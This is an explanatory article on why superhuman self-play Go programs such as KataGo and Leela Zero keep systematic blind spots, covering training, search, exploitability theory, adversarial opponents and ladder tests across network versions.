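# Systematic Blind Spots in Superhuman Self-Play Game Agents

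## How self-play agents learn Go and how their games are scored

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In one game from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, KataGo was winning easily but then lost a large ring of its stones, and with it the game. Until its opponent's move 189, it could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

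The opponent was another program, which Wang and colleagues had trained solely to beat KataGo and which loses to human amateurs. The KataGo network in that game dates from 2022, and KataGo's developers have since changed its training. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a blind spot, a recognisable class of positions that an otherwise very strong agent (here, a program that chooses moves) consistently misjudges and that weaker players handle correctly.

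It is odd that such errors survive training, given how these programs learn. KataGo learned Go through self-play, generating its own training data by playing games against copies of itself. The program scored each finished game by applying the rules to the final board, so the recorded winner was never wrong.

### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the empty points of a 19-by-19 grid of lines, which has 361 points. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when captured. Rule sets differ in detail, but Go programs mostly train under some version of the Tromp-Taylor rules. *The game of Go* sets out these rules in ten short statements that a computer can apply without a referee.

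Stones of one colour that touch horizontally or vertically form a connected group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group with only one liberty is in atari, and the opponent can normally capture it by playing there. Capture removes the whole group, whatever its size. After each move, the player first removes any opposing groups without liberties and then any of their own. A stone placed on a point with no liberties therefore survives if it captures something and is otherwise removed. Tromp and Taylor allow this "suicide", but the variant in course notes from the University of Alberta forbids it.

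An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. Suppose a black group encloses two separate single points and White has filled every liberty on the outside. White cannot fill both eyes in one move. A white stone played in either eye has no liberties and captures nothing, because Black still has the other eye, so the stone comes off the board immediately. The group is therefore safe even if Black never defends it. KataGo's published rules call such a group "pass-alive", meaning that no sequence of consecutive enemy moves can remove it. Players call a group dead when its owner can no longer prevent its capture, although its stones stay on the board until the opponent takes them.

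In some shapes, called ko, the two sides could take and retake a single stone forever, so Go forbids the immediate recapture. The Tromp-Taylor rules use a broader version, positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. A player who wants to retake the stone must first play somewhere else, preferably with a threat that the opponent has to answer, so a fight in one corner can depend on threats in another.

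A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then gets one point for every stone of their colour on the board and one for every empty intersection connected only to their stones, either directly or through other empty intersections. White also receives a bonus for moving second, called komi, which is typically 7.5 points. The half point prevents ties. If Black has 184 points and White has 177 before komi, White wins 184.5 to 184. If one of White's 177 points had gone to Black instead, Black would have won.

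People rarely play Go to the very end. The Alberta notes explain that they usually stop once they agree on which stones are dead and what the score will be. Strict Tromp-Taylor scoring does not use such agreements. A dead stone left on the board counts for its owner, and the empty area around it counts for neither player because it touches both colours. The opponent must capture the stone before the game ends to get those points. KataGo's training relaxes this slightly by not requiring the capture of stones inside pass-alive territory.

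### The network and the search

A program cannot choose moves by trying everything. A player has up to 362 options on a turn (361 points and a pass), games run to hundreds of turns, and the number of possible positions is around 10^172. Self-play programs make do with two estimates, which both come from one neural network. The standard recipe is that of AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write as

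$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here *s* is the position (the board now and over the last few turns, and whose move it is), *f* is the network and θ is its adjustable parameters. The vector **p** gives every possible move a probability of being the right choice, and the number *v*, between −1 and +1, is the expected result for the player to move. The part of the network that produces **p** is called the policy network and the part that produces *v* is called the value network, though they share most of their layers.

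The program then improves on these first guesses with tree search, which means looking ahead by building a tree of possible continuations. Each step of the search walks down the tree from the current position until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates the new position, and the result updates the averages along the path. One such step is a visit (some papers count "playouts", "rollouts" or "simulations", which come to nearly the same thing). On the way down, the search picks at every turn the move *m* with the highest value of a formula that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives for KataGo. In slightly simpler notation it is

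$$Q(m) + k\,P(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N(m)}$$

*Q(m)* is the average value of the positions examined so far after move *m*, from the viewpoint of the player choosing. *P(m)* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N(m)* is its number of visits, *N*<sub>all</sub> is the total number of visits to all the moves available at that point, and the constant *k* is 1.1. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well. The right-hand term favours moves that have a high policy probability and few visits, and it shrinks as their visits increase. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the policy controls the breadth of the tree and the value controls its depth, because a value estimate stands in for playing the line out to the end.

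The search therefore depends heavily on the network it is supposed to correct. Suppose the policy network gives a move a probability of one in a thousand, and the favourite move and the position as a whole both have an average value of 0.5. KataGo gives an untried move a provisional value up to 0.2 below the position's value. With those numbers, the formula selects the neglected move for the first time only after roughly 30,000 visits to the others. In its original training run, KataGo used at most 1,000 visits to choose each move.

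To soften this, AlphaZero and its successors mix random noise into the policy's probabilities during self-play, but only at the root of the tree, where the agent chooses the move it is about to play. In KataGo, noise makes up a quarter of the mixture.

### The training loop

Training starts from random parameters, so the first games are close to random play. After that the program repeats one cycle:

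1. The network looks at the current position and returns **p** and *v*.
2. The search spends its visits, 800 per move in AlphaZero's training, and returns a new set of move probabilities **π**, in proportion to the visits each move received.
3. The program draws a move from **π** and plays it. The same network then does the same for the other side, and so on to the end of the game.
4. The program scores the final board and records the outcome *z*, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.
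5. The training process samples positions from the stored games and adjusts θ so that **p** moves towards **π** and *v* moves towards *z*.
6. The updated network plays the next games.

For each position, the training files of Leela Zero, an open-source program of the same type, record the recent boards, the player to move, 362 search probabilities and the game's result as 1 or −1. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate them.

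The adjustment in step 5 reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from their targets. For one position Silver and colleagues define it as

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

- *z* is the outcome of the game that contained the position, from the viewpoint of the player to move there, and *v* is the network's prediction of it. The squared difference is the value error.
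- **π** holds the search's move probabilities and **p** the network's. The symbol ⊤ means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up. This term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when **p** equals **π**.
- θ is the list of the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and the constant *c* sets how strongly the loss discourages large parameters.

When the network gives a position *v* = 0.9, the value error is 0.01 if the player goes on to win and 3.61 if the player loses. Training therefore penalizes a confident mistake heavily, but only if training games reach the position and end in results that contradict the network's estimate.

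KataGo's loss replaces the squared error with a cross-entropy on winning and losing, and adds terms for the final score and for which player ends up owning each point of the board. Wu added these terms because a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board decided the game, whereas ownership shows which region the network evaluated wrongly. In shorter test runs, training without the ownership and score terms took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

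### What is exact and what is estimated

The program knows the exact rules: which moves are legal, which stones are captured and who has won a finished game. The search applies the same rules when one of its lines reaches the end of a game, but the program only estimates the value of earlier positions. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on AlphaZero's chess, defines the reward as the result at the end of the game and zero in every position before it. No part of the loop directly checks whether a group was alive at move 120. The value *v* and **p** are both learned guesses, and both guide the search that produces **π**.

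Even *z* is exact only for the game as a whole. If Black has a won position at move 100 but makes a losing mistake at move 150, the position at move 100 is still recorded as a loss for Black, which is misleading. Wu describes the value target as "only one noisy binary result per entire game". Over many games the noise averages out, but the average approaches the result expected when this agent plays both sides from that position, which might differ from the result of perfect play. Exact scoring also doesn't determine how often self-play reaches a given kind of position.

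Some programs weaken the check by resigning. Wu notes that AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook, end self-play games early when one side looks lost, so the recorded winner of those games depends on the value network's estimate. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that early in training the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the stored games became less varied. They responded by sampling equal numbers of Black wins and White wins. KataGo plays its self-play games to the end, except for 2.5% of positions, where it tries an alternative move and uses the search's win estimate as the target.

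### Four programs and what "superhuman" means for them

**AlphaZero** (2017) applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi. It followed DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games and beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. The AlphaZero paper reports no games of Go against people, so the evidence for superhuman strength comes from comparisons with other programs. After eight hours of training, AlphaZero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and it later won 60 of 100 games against an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

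**Leela Zero** is Gian-Carlo Pascutto's open reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had not released AlphaGo Zero's trained network, and recomputing it would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, according to Leela Zero's documentation, so volunteers shared the work on their own computers. Leela Zero's strength, too, is known mainly from games against other programs.

ELF OpenGo has the most direct evidence. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced the release of its code and trained model, and Tian and colleagues report that an early version won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The program took under 50 seconds a move, or about 80,000 visits, and the humans had no time limit. Twenty games is a small sample, and Wang and colleagues calculate that the result supports, at 95% confidence, a true win rate of at least 83%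 against players of that class. In some of these games, the program's estimate of its own chances dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders (long chases across the board), but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

David Wu developed **KataGo** while at the trading firm Jane Street. Its first main training run took 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips and used about a fiftieth of the computing that went into ELF OpenGo. KataGo then beat ELF OpenGo in 239 of 400 games, with 1,600 visits a move on each side. Training later continued on volunteers' machines. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network had used at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one chip).

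That network's strength depends on how far it looks ahead. Wang and colleagues rated it on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The best human was rated 3,845 at the time.

| Search by the 2022 KataGo network | Estimated Elo | Rough human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network only) | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 visits a move | 3,063 | Top 500 in the world |
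| 512 visits a move | 4,500 | Over 600 points above the best human |

They put the crossing into superhuman play at about 128 visits. KataGo was using 1,600 when it lost the ring.

These figures come from a chain of comparisons. Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF OpenGo at 80,000 visits would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, used matches between programs to compare KataGo with it, and extrapolated across different amounts of search. The comparisons are valid only if strength is transitive, so that a player who beats a stronger opponent also beats a weaker one. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary opponents, but it failed for the program that captured the ring, which beat KataGo and lost to a novice on the research team.

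## Why an exact result does not cover positions that self-play rarely reaches

Exact scores for finished games give the network no information about positions that those games never reached. They can also mislead the network about positions that both copies of the agent play badly.

### Average error and rare positions

Training adjusts the network to reduce its average loss over positions sampled from self-play games, so a kind of position that seldom comes up has little influence. Suppose, to invent an example, that one self-play position in 100,000 belongs to a rare class. On a scale from 0 to 1, the value network's error is 0.9 in that class and 0.05 everywhere else. The average error is

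$$0.00001 \times 0.9 + 0.99999 \times 0.05 = 0.0500085$$

If an opponent steers every game into the rare class, the agent's error is 0.9 on the positions it faces there. But reducing the error on that class to 0.05 would lower the average error by only 0.0000085. Reducing the error on ordinary positions from 0.05 to 0.0499915 would lower the average by as much.

There would also be little data to learn from. Wu reports that KataGo's 19-day run produced about 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, and that training drew on at most about the latest 22 million positions. At the hypothetical rate, about 220 of those would be in the rare class, and any that came from the same game would share a single result.

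A standard inequality shows how far a low training error carries over to other positions. Let *p(s)* be the frequency of positions of kind *s* in training, *q(s)* their frequency in games against some new opponent, and *e(s)* the error on them. Then

$$\sum_s q(s)\,e(s) = \sum_s p(s)\,\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}\,e(s) \;\le\; \left(\max_s \frac{q(s)}{p(s)}\right)\sum_s p(s)\,e(s)$$

The error against the new opponent is at most the training error multiplied by the largest ratio of a position's frequency in the new games to its frequency in training. This ratio measures coverage, or how well the training positions represent those on which the agent may later be tested. If the new games resemble the training games, the ratio is near 1 and the guarantee is useful. In the invented example the ratio is 100,000, so the bound is about 5,001. No error can exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. To guarantee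 an error of at most 0.1 in the rare class, the average training error would have to be at most one in a million. If training never visits the class, the ratio is infinite. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, count a strategy as covered by a data set only if this ratio is finite.

A network can still judge a position correctly where the bound is vacuous. Nearly every Go position after the opening is new to it, and it judges most of them well because they resemble positions it has seen. The danger is that it learns a rule of thumb that works on common positions and fails on rare ones. David Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, estimates that networks' faulty method for judging groups that loop round on themselves works on "99.9%+" of the data in natural games. Even where the method is unsound, the group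 often survives, so the recorded result matches the network's judgement. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes Leela Zero as having learned "heuristics on top of heuristics", and points to positions in which it could not tell that a large group was in atari. Testers should therefore look for rare positions that are exceptions to something that is usually true.

Many such positions are rare because they follow a mistake that strong players don't make. In the forum thread *SL vs RL*, Christopher Whittington describes a chess program he had trained on sensible games. When its opponent gave check with an undefended queen, the policy network gave the winning capture a probability of about 0.005, because players in sensible games almost never leave a queen there. Rémi Coulom, a Go programmer, replied in April 2019 that self-play has the same problem. The weak moves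 of early self-play drop out of the training data, and the network then learns only from strong players, but the search still has to refute bad moves that those players would never try. Coulom named ladders as a severe case.

The randomness in self-play gives only limited help in reaching rare positions. According to Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, AlphaZero draws its moves at random only near the start of a game and afterwards plays the most-visited move. Every game also begins from the empty board. Later in the game, only the noise at the root of the search is left to produce unusual positions, and a long plan needs several unlikely moves in a row. If each of five necessary moves had a one-in-ten chance (another invented figure), the sequence would occur once in 100,000 attempts.

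### When both copies share an error

Even when self-play reaches a position, both sides may misplay it, and the recorded results then reflect how the agent plays rather than how a perfect player would.

Imagine a position in which Black's large group looks safe, but White has one move that kills it and wins the game. Suppose that White finds this move in a fraction ε of the self-play games and that Black wins all the others. From Black's side the average result is

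$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 1 + \varepsilon \times (-1) = 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01, the average is 0.98. A value network that minimises its squared error on this position therefore gives Black 0.98, although the value under perfect play is −1. If neither copy ever finds the move, the network can give Black exactly 1 and have no training error there. The winner of every game is recorded correctly, and more games of the same kind would only confirm the estimate.

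Go players discussed this possibility as early as January 2018, in the forum thread *Leela Zero Stuck*. Uberdude pointed to a game in which Leela Zero had trouble with ladders against a human. moha had expected the program to learn that it could not read ladders and to avoid unclear ones when it was ahead. Bill Spight suggested "mutual blindness": if neither copy of the program can read whether a ladder works, they don't play it out, and the network gets no evidence. moha then agreed that the program had no reason to avoid ladders, since its training opponent couldn't read them either.

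Self-play probably removes simple weaknesses, because a copy that finds one wins more games by exploiting it. Wang and colleagues argue that self-play tends to find the exploits that are easy to discover, and so protects the agent against them. But this requires one of the copies to find the exploit, and they all share the same network, so they prioritise the same moves.

### How search can protect a wrong belief

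The search formula multiplies its bonus for neglected moves by the policy network's probability for each move. The search would eventually reach a neglected move, but it may run out of visits first. A contributor to *mini-max with Policy and Value network*, a thread on a mailing list for Go programmers, worried that this weighting makes a program "100% blind" to whatever the policy network misses, which slightly overstates the problem.

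Training can reinforce the search's neglect of a good move, because the policy network learns from the search's visit counts. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 0.001, and the search spends all 800 of its visits on other moves. The training target for the good move is then zero, so the update lowers its probability further, and the next network's search is even less likely to try it. The program also never plays the move, so no game result can provide evidence that it is good.

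Search does sometimes extend beyond the moves it initially prefers. In *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, the forum user xela (2020) traced Leela Zero's search visit by visit in a position where Black had just threatened some white stones. The program first put White's chances at 76%, but the value of its preferred white reply fell to 58% as soon as the search examined it. For the next 20 or so visits, the search examined only two replies. Once it had found good black answers to both, their values dropped below the provisional value that Leela Zero gives to untried moves, so it tried a third reply at visit 22 and another at visit 27. In ordinary positions, where the preferred moves keep their value, the same search builds a narrow, deep tree.

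A low policy probability for a good move does the most harm when the value network also overrates the moves the policy prefers, because nothing then prompts the search to consider other moves. This combination is plausible because the two networks share most of their layers and learn from the same games.

In Spight (2019), *Confirmation bias in neural nets?*, players discussed this kind of feedback. There, moha argued that some blind spots develop because the search never looks at a key move, and that a few visits to unpromising moves would remedy this with little extra search. In moha's view, the strongest player "is not necessarily the best teacher", since a narrow search wins more games but produces less varied training data. Uberdude pointed out that the wider search needed to avoid overlooking a move at the very next turn conflicts with the need to follow one line a long way down when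 reading a ladder. These players based their diagnoses on watching the program, not on controlled experiments, but the diagnoses fit what the formula would produce.

Wu saw a related problem while developing KataGo. Even when the random noise drew attention to a good move, the first evaluation might be poor, and the search would then abandon it. KataGo's training therefore guarantees a minimum number of visits to any move at the root that has received at least one:

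$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2\,P\,N_{\text{all}}}$$

*P* is the move's probability after the noise, and *N*<sub>all</sub> is the total number of visits so far. A move with *P* = 0.05 in a search of 1,000 visits gets at least 10. To avoid teaching the policy bad moves, KataGo then removes the extra visits from the training target unless the move turned out to be good in the search. The extra visits help with moves whose benefit appears quickly. If the benefit appears only after a long sequence, ten visits will probably not reach it, and the same value network evaluates the positions where they stop. The guaranteed minimum also doesn't apply deeper in the tree.

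A user of Leela Zero's network 203 reported that, even with 10,000 playouts, the program overlooked the danger of filling one of its own liberties. Spight suggested in *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* that the program may never have encountered this kind of urgent situation in training, or may have encountered it and misplayed it in self-play. The user's report alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

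### Exploitability

A player's strategy is a complete plan that fixes its choice, or the probabilities of its choices, in every position. Go is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define how much a strategy can lose to the worst possible opponent. For the player of colour *i*, who uses strategy π<sub>i</sub> against an opponent's strategy σ, the shortfall is

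$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^{*} - \min_{\sigma}\, v_i(\pi_i, \sigma)$$

Here *v*<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>, σ) is the player's expected result, and *v*<sub>i</sub>* is the value of the game to that colour when both sides play perfectly. The best response is the opponent's strategy that achieves the minimum. Exploitability is the average of the shortfalls for Black and White. It is zero only when the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

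Suppose a Go agent always plays the same move in the same position, and a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Komi rules out ties, so one colour wins under perfect play. When the agent plays the losing colour, its shortfall is 0, because a perfect opponent would beat anyone. When it plays the winning colour, its shortfall is 2 if any line of play beats it and 0 otherwise. Its exploitability, averaged over the two colours, is therefore either 0 or 1.

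This makes the measure exact but crude. Timbers and colleagues observe that, by this definition, a strong chess program with one losing line is just as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They propose measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training an attacker needs. Nobody can compute a best response in full-size Go, because that would require searching the whole game tree. A tester can still get a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response does at least as well as any opponent that beats the agent.

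An agent with low exploitability needs good responses to every opponent, which places heavy demands on its data. Cui and Du show why with two small games. Each player picks one of two actions, and the table gives the first player's payoff, which the first player tries to maximize and the second tries to minimize.

| | Second player picks b₁ | Second player picks b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First player picks a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
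| First player picks a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is a₁ against b₁ in game 1 and a₂ against b₂ in game 2. A data set with any number of plays of every combination except a₂ against b₁ includes equilibrium play for both games, but a learner cannot tell from it which game is being played, and therefore which action is safe. Cui and Du prove that a learner needs data on each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy the opponent might use, and that no weaker condition is enough, even when the players take turns. Records of two perfect Go players would therefore not be enough without records of perfect replies to bad moves.

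Unlike their learner, which works from a fixed data set, a Go program knows the rules, can search and keeps playing new games, so it can fill gaps that their learner could not. But the new games still come from its current way of playing.

### Why one might expect self-play to be robust

There is, however, a serious theoretical case that self-play can produce strategies without exploitable weaknesses. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to all of the opponent's past actions. Julia Robinson proved that year that in a two-player zero-sum game the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) extends the idea to neural networks. Its method approached an equilibrium in Leduc poker, a very small form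 of poker, where common reinforcement learning methods diverged.

Go programs depart from this ideal in several ways. They make small improvements to a network instead of computing best responses. The theorem also concerns the average of all past strategies, but programs such as KataGo compete with a recent network. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) begins its construction with a version in which the players repeat one action 3*q* + 5 times in round *q*, the next 3*q* + 6 times and the last 3*q* + 7 times. Each player's long-run average approaches one third for each action, which is unbeatable. But at almost any moment a player is in the middle of a long run of one action, and an opponent who knew this could win every time.

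Convergence can also be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap to equilibrium shrinks in proportion to *t*<sup>−1/2</sup> after *t* steps. Yuanhao Wang disproved this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) with a game of ten actions per player, where the rate is *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>. Abernethy and colleagues then proved that for every whole number *k* ≥ 2, there is a game with a rate of *t*<sup>−1/k</sup>. Their game for *k* = 8 has 76 actions, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many steps. These results rule out a general guarantee of reasonable speed, but they don't show that convergence in Go is equally slow, because the games were built to be difficult.

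The averaging problem matters less in Go, where perfect play needs no randomness. A theorem by Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, comes closer to the actual training loop. They studied a method modelled on AlphaGo Zero and proved that the largest error of its value estimates, over all positions, shrinks by a constant factor in each round of training. The theorem has three conditions:

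- Search must improve the estimates, on average, in any position where the method applies it.
- Exploration must reach a representative set of positions within a bounded expected time.
- The network must generalise from those positions so well that its expected worst error anywhere stays in proportion to the error in its training data.

If these conditions hold, blind spots disappear with enough training. In practice, each condition is doubtful for blind-spot positions. A search with a limited number of visits can leave a wrong estimate in place, self-play may almost never reach these positions, and a low average error does not limit the worst error. Shah and colleagues give a version that provably meets the conditions, but it explores at random and predicts from nearby examples instead of using a neural network. To reach an error of ε, it needs a number of steps that grows roughly as ε<sup>−(d+4)</sup>,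 where *d* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a position. A Go board has 361 points, and at ε = 0.1 each added dimension multiplies the number of steps by about ten.

### Do strong players beat weak ones reliably?

The structure of real games is another reason for optimism. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that strategies in games such as Go form something like a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents non-transitivity, meaning cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The top is wide in the middle and narrows towards perfect play, so an already strong agent would have few cycles left to get caught in, and beating its previous version would usually be real progress.

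Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle is very wide. Two Go players could each use half the board to signal an identity number through the order and placement of their stones, then use a table agreed in advance to decide who wins. This gives a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. The evidence for the narrowing near the top is experimental. For each game, they collected about 1,000 agents by varying the depth and random seeds of standard search programs, including some that tried to lose, and recorded who beat whom. The expected shape appeared in all the real games they tried, although their Go board was only 3 by 3. *JiangJun* (2023), on the Chinese chess game Xiangqi, reports the same pattern in real-world game data, with the most cycles at middling strength.

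A sample of general-purpose players can miss an opponent trained only to beat one particular agent. Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent, which beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. This contradicts the simplest form of the spinning top, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. It is consistent with the looser form that Czarnecki and colleagues also define, in which a stronger cluster of strategies only has to do at least as well as a weaker cluster when each side uses its best mixture. But someone testing a single fixed network gets little assurance from the looser form, because it allows the network to lose to a much weaker player.

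Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm trained to beat a given set of opponents may find a strategy that beats them but is otherwise very weak. They cite the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Their theorem guarantees steady improvement only if the training opponents include a full cluster of strategies at some level, with all its styles of play. In ordinary self-play, the opponents are the current agent and perhaps some recent versions of it, which tend to play similarly.

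## Testing known weak points with chosen positions

The easiest way to test for a blind spot is to set up a position that probes a suspected weakness and record what the agent does. This requires no training and no opponent. But the tester must know the right answer without relying on the agent, so the best positions are those where the right answer follows from the rules or a short argument.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a chess position in which White can checkmate in one move. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a self-play chess program, gives the mating move a probability of 28.8% and gives 35.8% to a pawn capture that does not end the game. A search would correct this mistake within a few visits, because the game ends as soon as the search tries the mating move. Testers should therefore always report how many visits the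 agent used.

### How a ladder works

In Go, the standard test of this kind is the ladder, which proceeds as follows:

1. White plays next to a black stone, leaving it with one liberty.
2. Black adds a stone on that liberty, and the enlarged group has two liberties.
3. White fills one of them, which puts the group in atari again.
4. Black extends onto the last liberty. The same shape now recurs one step further along the diagonal, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

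A few moves later the board looks like this, where X is Black, O is White and the asterisk is Black's only liberty:

```
.  .  O  *  .  .
.  O  X  X  O  .
O  X  X  O  .  .
O  X  O  .  .  .
.  O  .  .  .  .
```

If the chase reaches the edge of the board or a suitably placed white stone, Black runs out of room and White captures the whole group. If it reaches a black stone, called a ladder breaker, the group connects to that stone and escapes. White is then usually in serious trouble, because the chase has left weak white stones all along its path. A ladder across the whole board takes about 60 moves, and a single stone near the far corner can decide the game.

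Beginners learn ladders early because each side has only one sensible move at every step. A player can follow the diagonal by eye and see what is in the way. According to a reply to MikeKyle in *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, some players use a shortcut and only check for stones in a diagonal band six points wide.

### Why networks learn ladders late

Self-play programs learn ladders at a different stage from people. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero discovered openings, ko fights and endgame technique from first principles. They were surprised that it learned ladders only much later in training.

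Tian and colleagues measured the problem in ELF OpenGo in 2019. They extracted the decisive position from each of 100 games with ladders, played on an internet server where an early version of the program had competed. They added rotations and reflections of these positions, then tested networks from every stage of a new training run. The error rate generally fell while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) stayed constant, but rose after each reduction in that rate before falling again. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 rollouts a move generally helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training, and Tian and colleagues conclude that it never fully mastered ladders.

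One difficulty with ladders is the distance they can cover. Programs such as Leela Zero use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from a point and its immediate neighbours. The layers come in blocks of two, so a stone's influence spreads at most two points per block, or about ten points in a five-block network, on a board 19 points wide. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks have no built-in tendency that suits ladders, and so memorise specific situations. Facebook AI Research (2019) adds that each extra length of ladder probably requires extra training.

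Search has difficulties of its own, because it must follow one line for dozens of moves. As Facebook AI Research explains, even if each correct move has a high probability, the probability of picking all of them is low. With a probability of 0.95 per move (an invented figure), a program would pick 60 correct moves in a row with probability

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

Visits to side branches don't bring KataGo's or Leela Zero's search any closer to the end of the ladder, even though neither program chooses moves in the search tree purely at random.

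Self-play also gives programs confusing evidence about ladders. In the 2018 discussion that Uberdude started, kwhyte pointed out that a weak program may chase a group a third of the way across the board and then play elsewhere, which ends badly even if the ladder would have worked. The program could learn from this either to avoid unclear ladders or to finish the ones it starts. Stronger programs rarely play out long ladders, which is the problem Coulom described.

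### Seven Leela Zero networks on the same ladder

The most detailed test of Leela Zero is *How LZ reads out ladders*, by the player xela, who gave each of seven networks from different stages of the project 2,000 playouts per position. Both test positions have the same stones in one corner, where White can start a ladder. The stones in the other corners differ, so the ladder works in one position and fails in the other. xela tested each network on each position twice, once with White deciding whether to start the ladder and once with Black to move after White had started it, for a total of 28 tests. The table shows White's decision.

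| Network | Blocks | Working ladder: policy probability of starting it | Decision | Broken ladder: policy probability of starting it | Playouts spent on it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | Wrong | 29% | 239 | Right |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | Right | 57% | 494 | Right |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | Right | 54% | 494 | Right |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | Right | 47% | 1,852 | Wrong |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | Right | 93% | 1,983 | Wrong |
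| 173 | 20 | 78% | Right | 82% | 1,943 | Wrong |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | Right | 3% | 4 | Right |

The first six networks' policy probabilities hardly differed between the two positions. Network 157 even gave the ladder a slightly higher probability when it was broken. Only network 258's policy depended strongly on the distant stones.

Testing the positions in pairs also shows that Network 45 chose the same alternative move whether or not the ladder worked, so its correct answer on the broken ladder is no evidence that it had read the ladder. When xela let it run for a million playouts on the working ladder, 967,909 went to the inferior move and 13,831 to the ladder. This network had trained on about 1.5 million self-play games and could challenge strong amateurs.

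Networks 57 and 91 got the broken ladder right by searching far enough to find that Black escapes, which took network 57 a little over 500 playouts. The later and stronger network 116 gave Black's escape a policy probability of only 6% and searched it for 34 playouts. It followed the ladder only to about the middle of the board, several steps short of the ladder breaker, where its value network rated the position 79% for White. In xela's interpretation, the policy had become sharp enough to cut the search short but not accurate enough to judge the ladder correctly.

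The error did not shrink steadily with more training and a bigger network. It appeared at 10 blocks, persisted at 15 and 20, and was gone at 40. The test does not separate the effects of network size and training, because the later networks were larger and had trained more. It also covers only one corner pattern, but that pattern does occur in real play. Bill Spight found two professional games, from 1941 and 2001, that reached the position with the working ladder.

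A network could pass these tests by associating stones of a certain colour in the far corner with a broken ladder. Uberdude therefore suggested moving the breaker sideways one point at a time, to see whether the network's answer changes when the stone stops breaking the ladder. This is a good check for any suspected blind spot because the tester knows exactly where the right answer changes.

### Ladder errors that remained

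A ladder that the program must decide on immediately is easier than one that arises deeper in the search. Another player, ez4u, tried the later network 266 on the working ladder. It correctly started the ladder, so ez4u had Black reply in the opposite corner with a move that broke the ladder. White now needed to deal with the escape, but after 1.3 million playouts the program still preferred a local answer in that corner, which did not repair the ladder. Only three of the playouts that followed this answer explored Black's escape. Once ez4u played the escape on the board, the program found the consequences within 2,000 playouts, and its estimate of White's chances fell. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same situation in 252 playouts.

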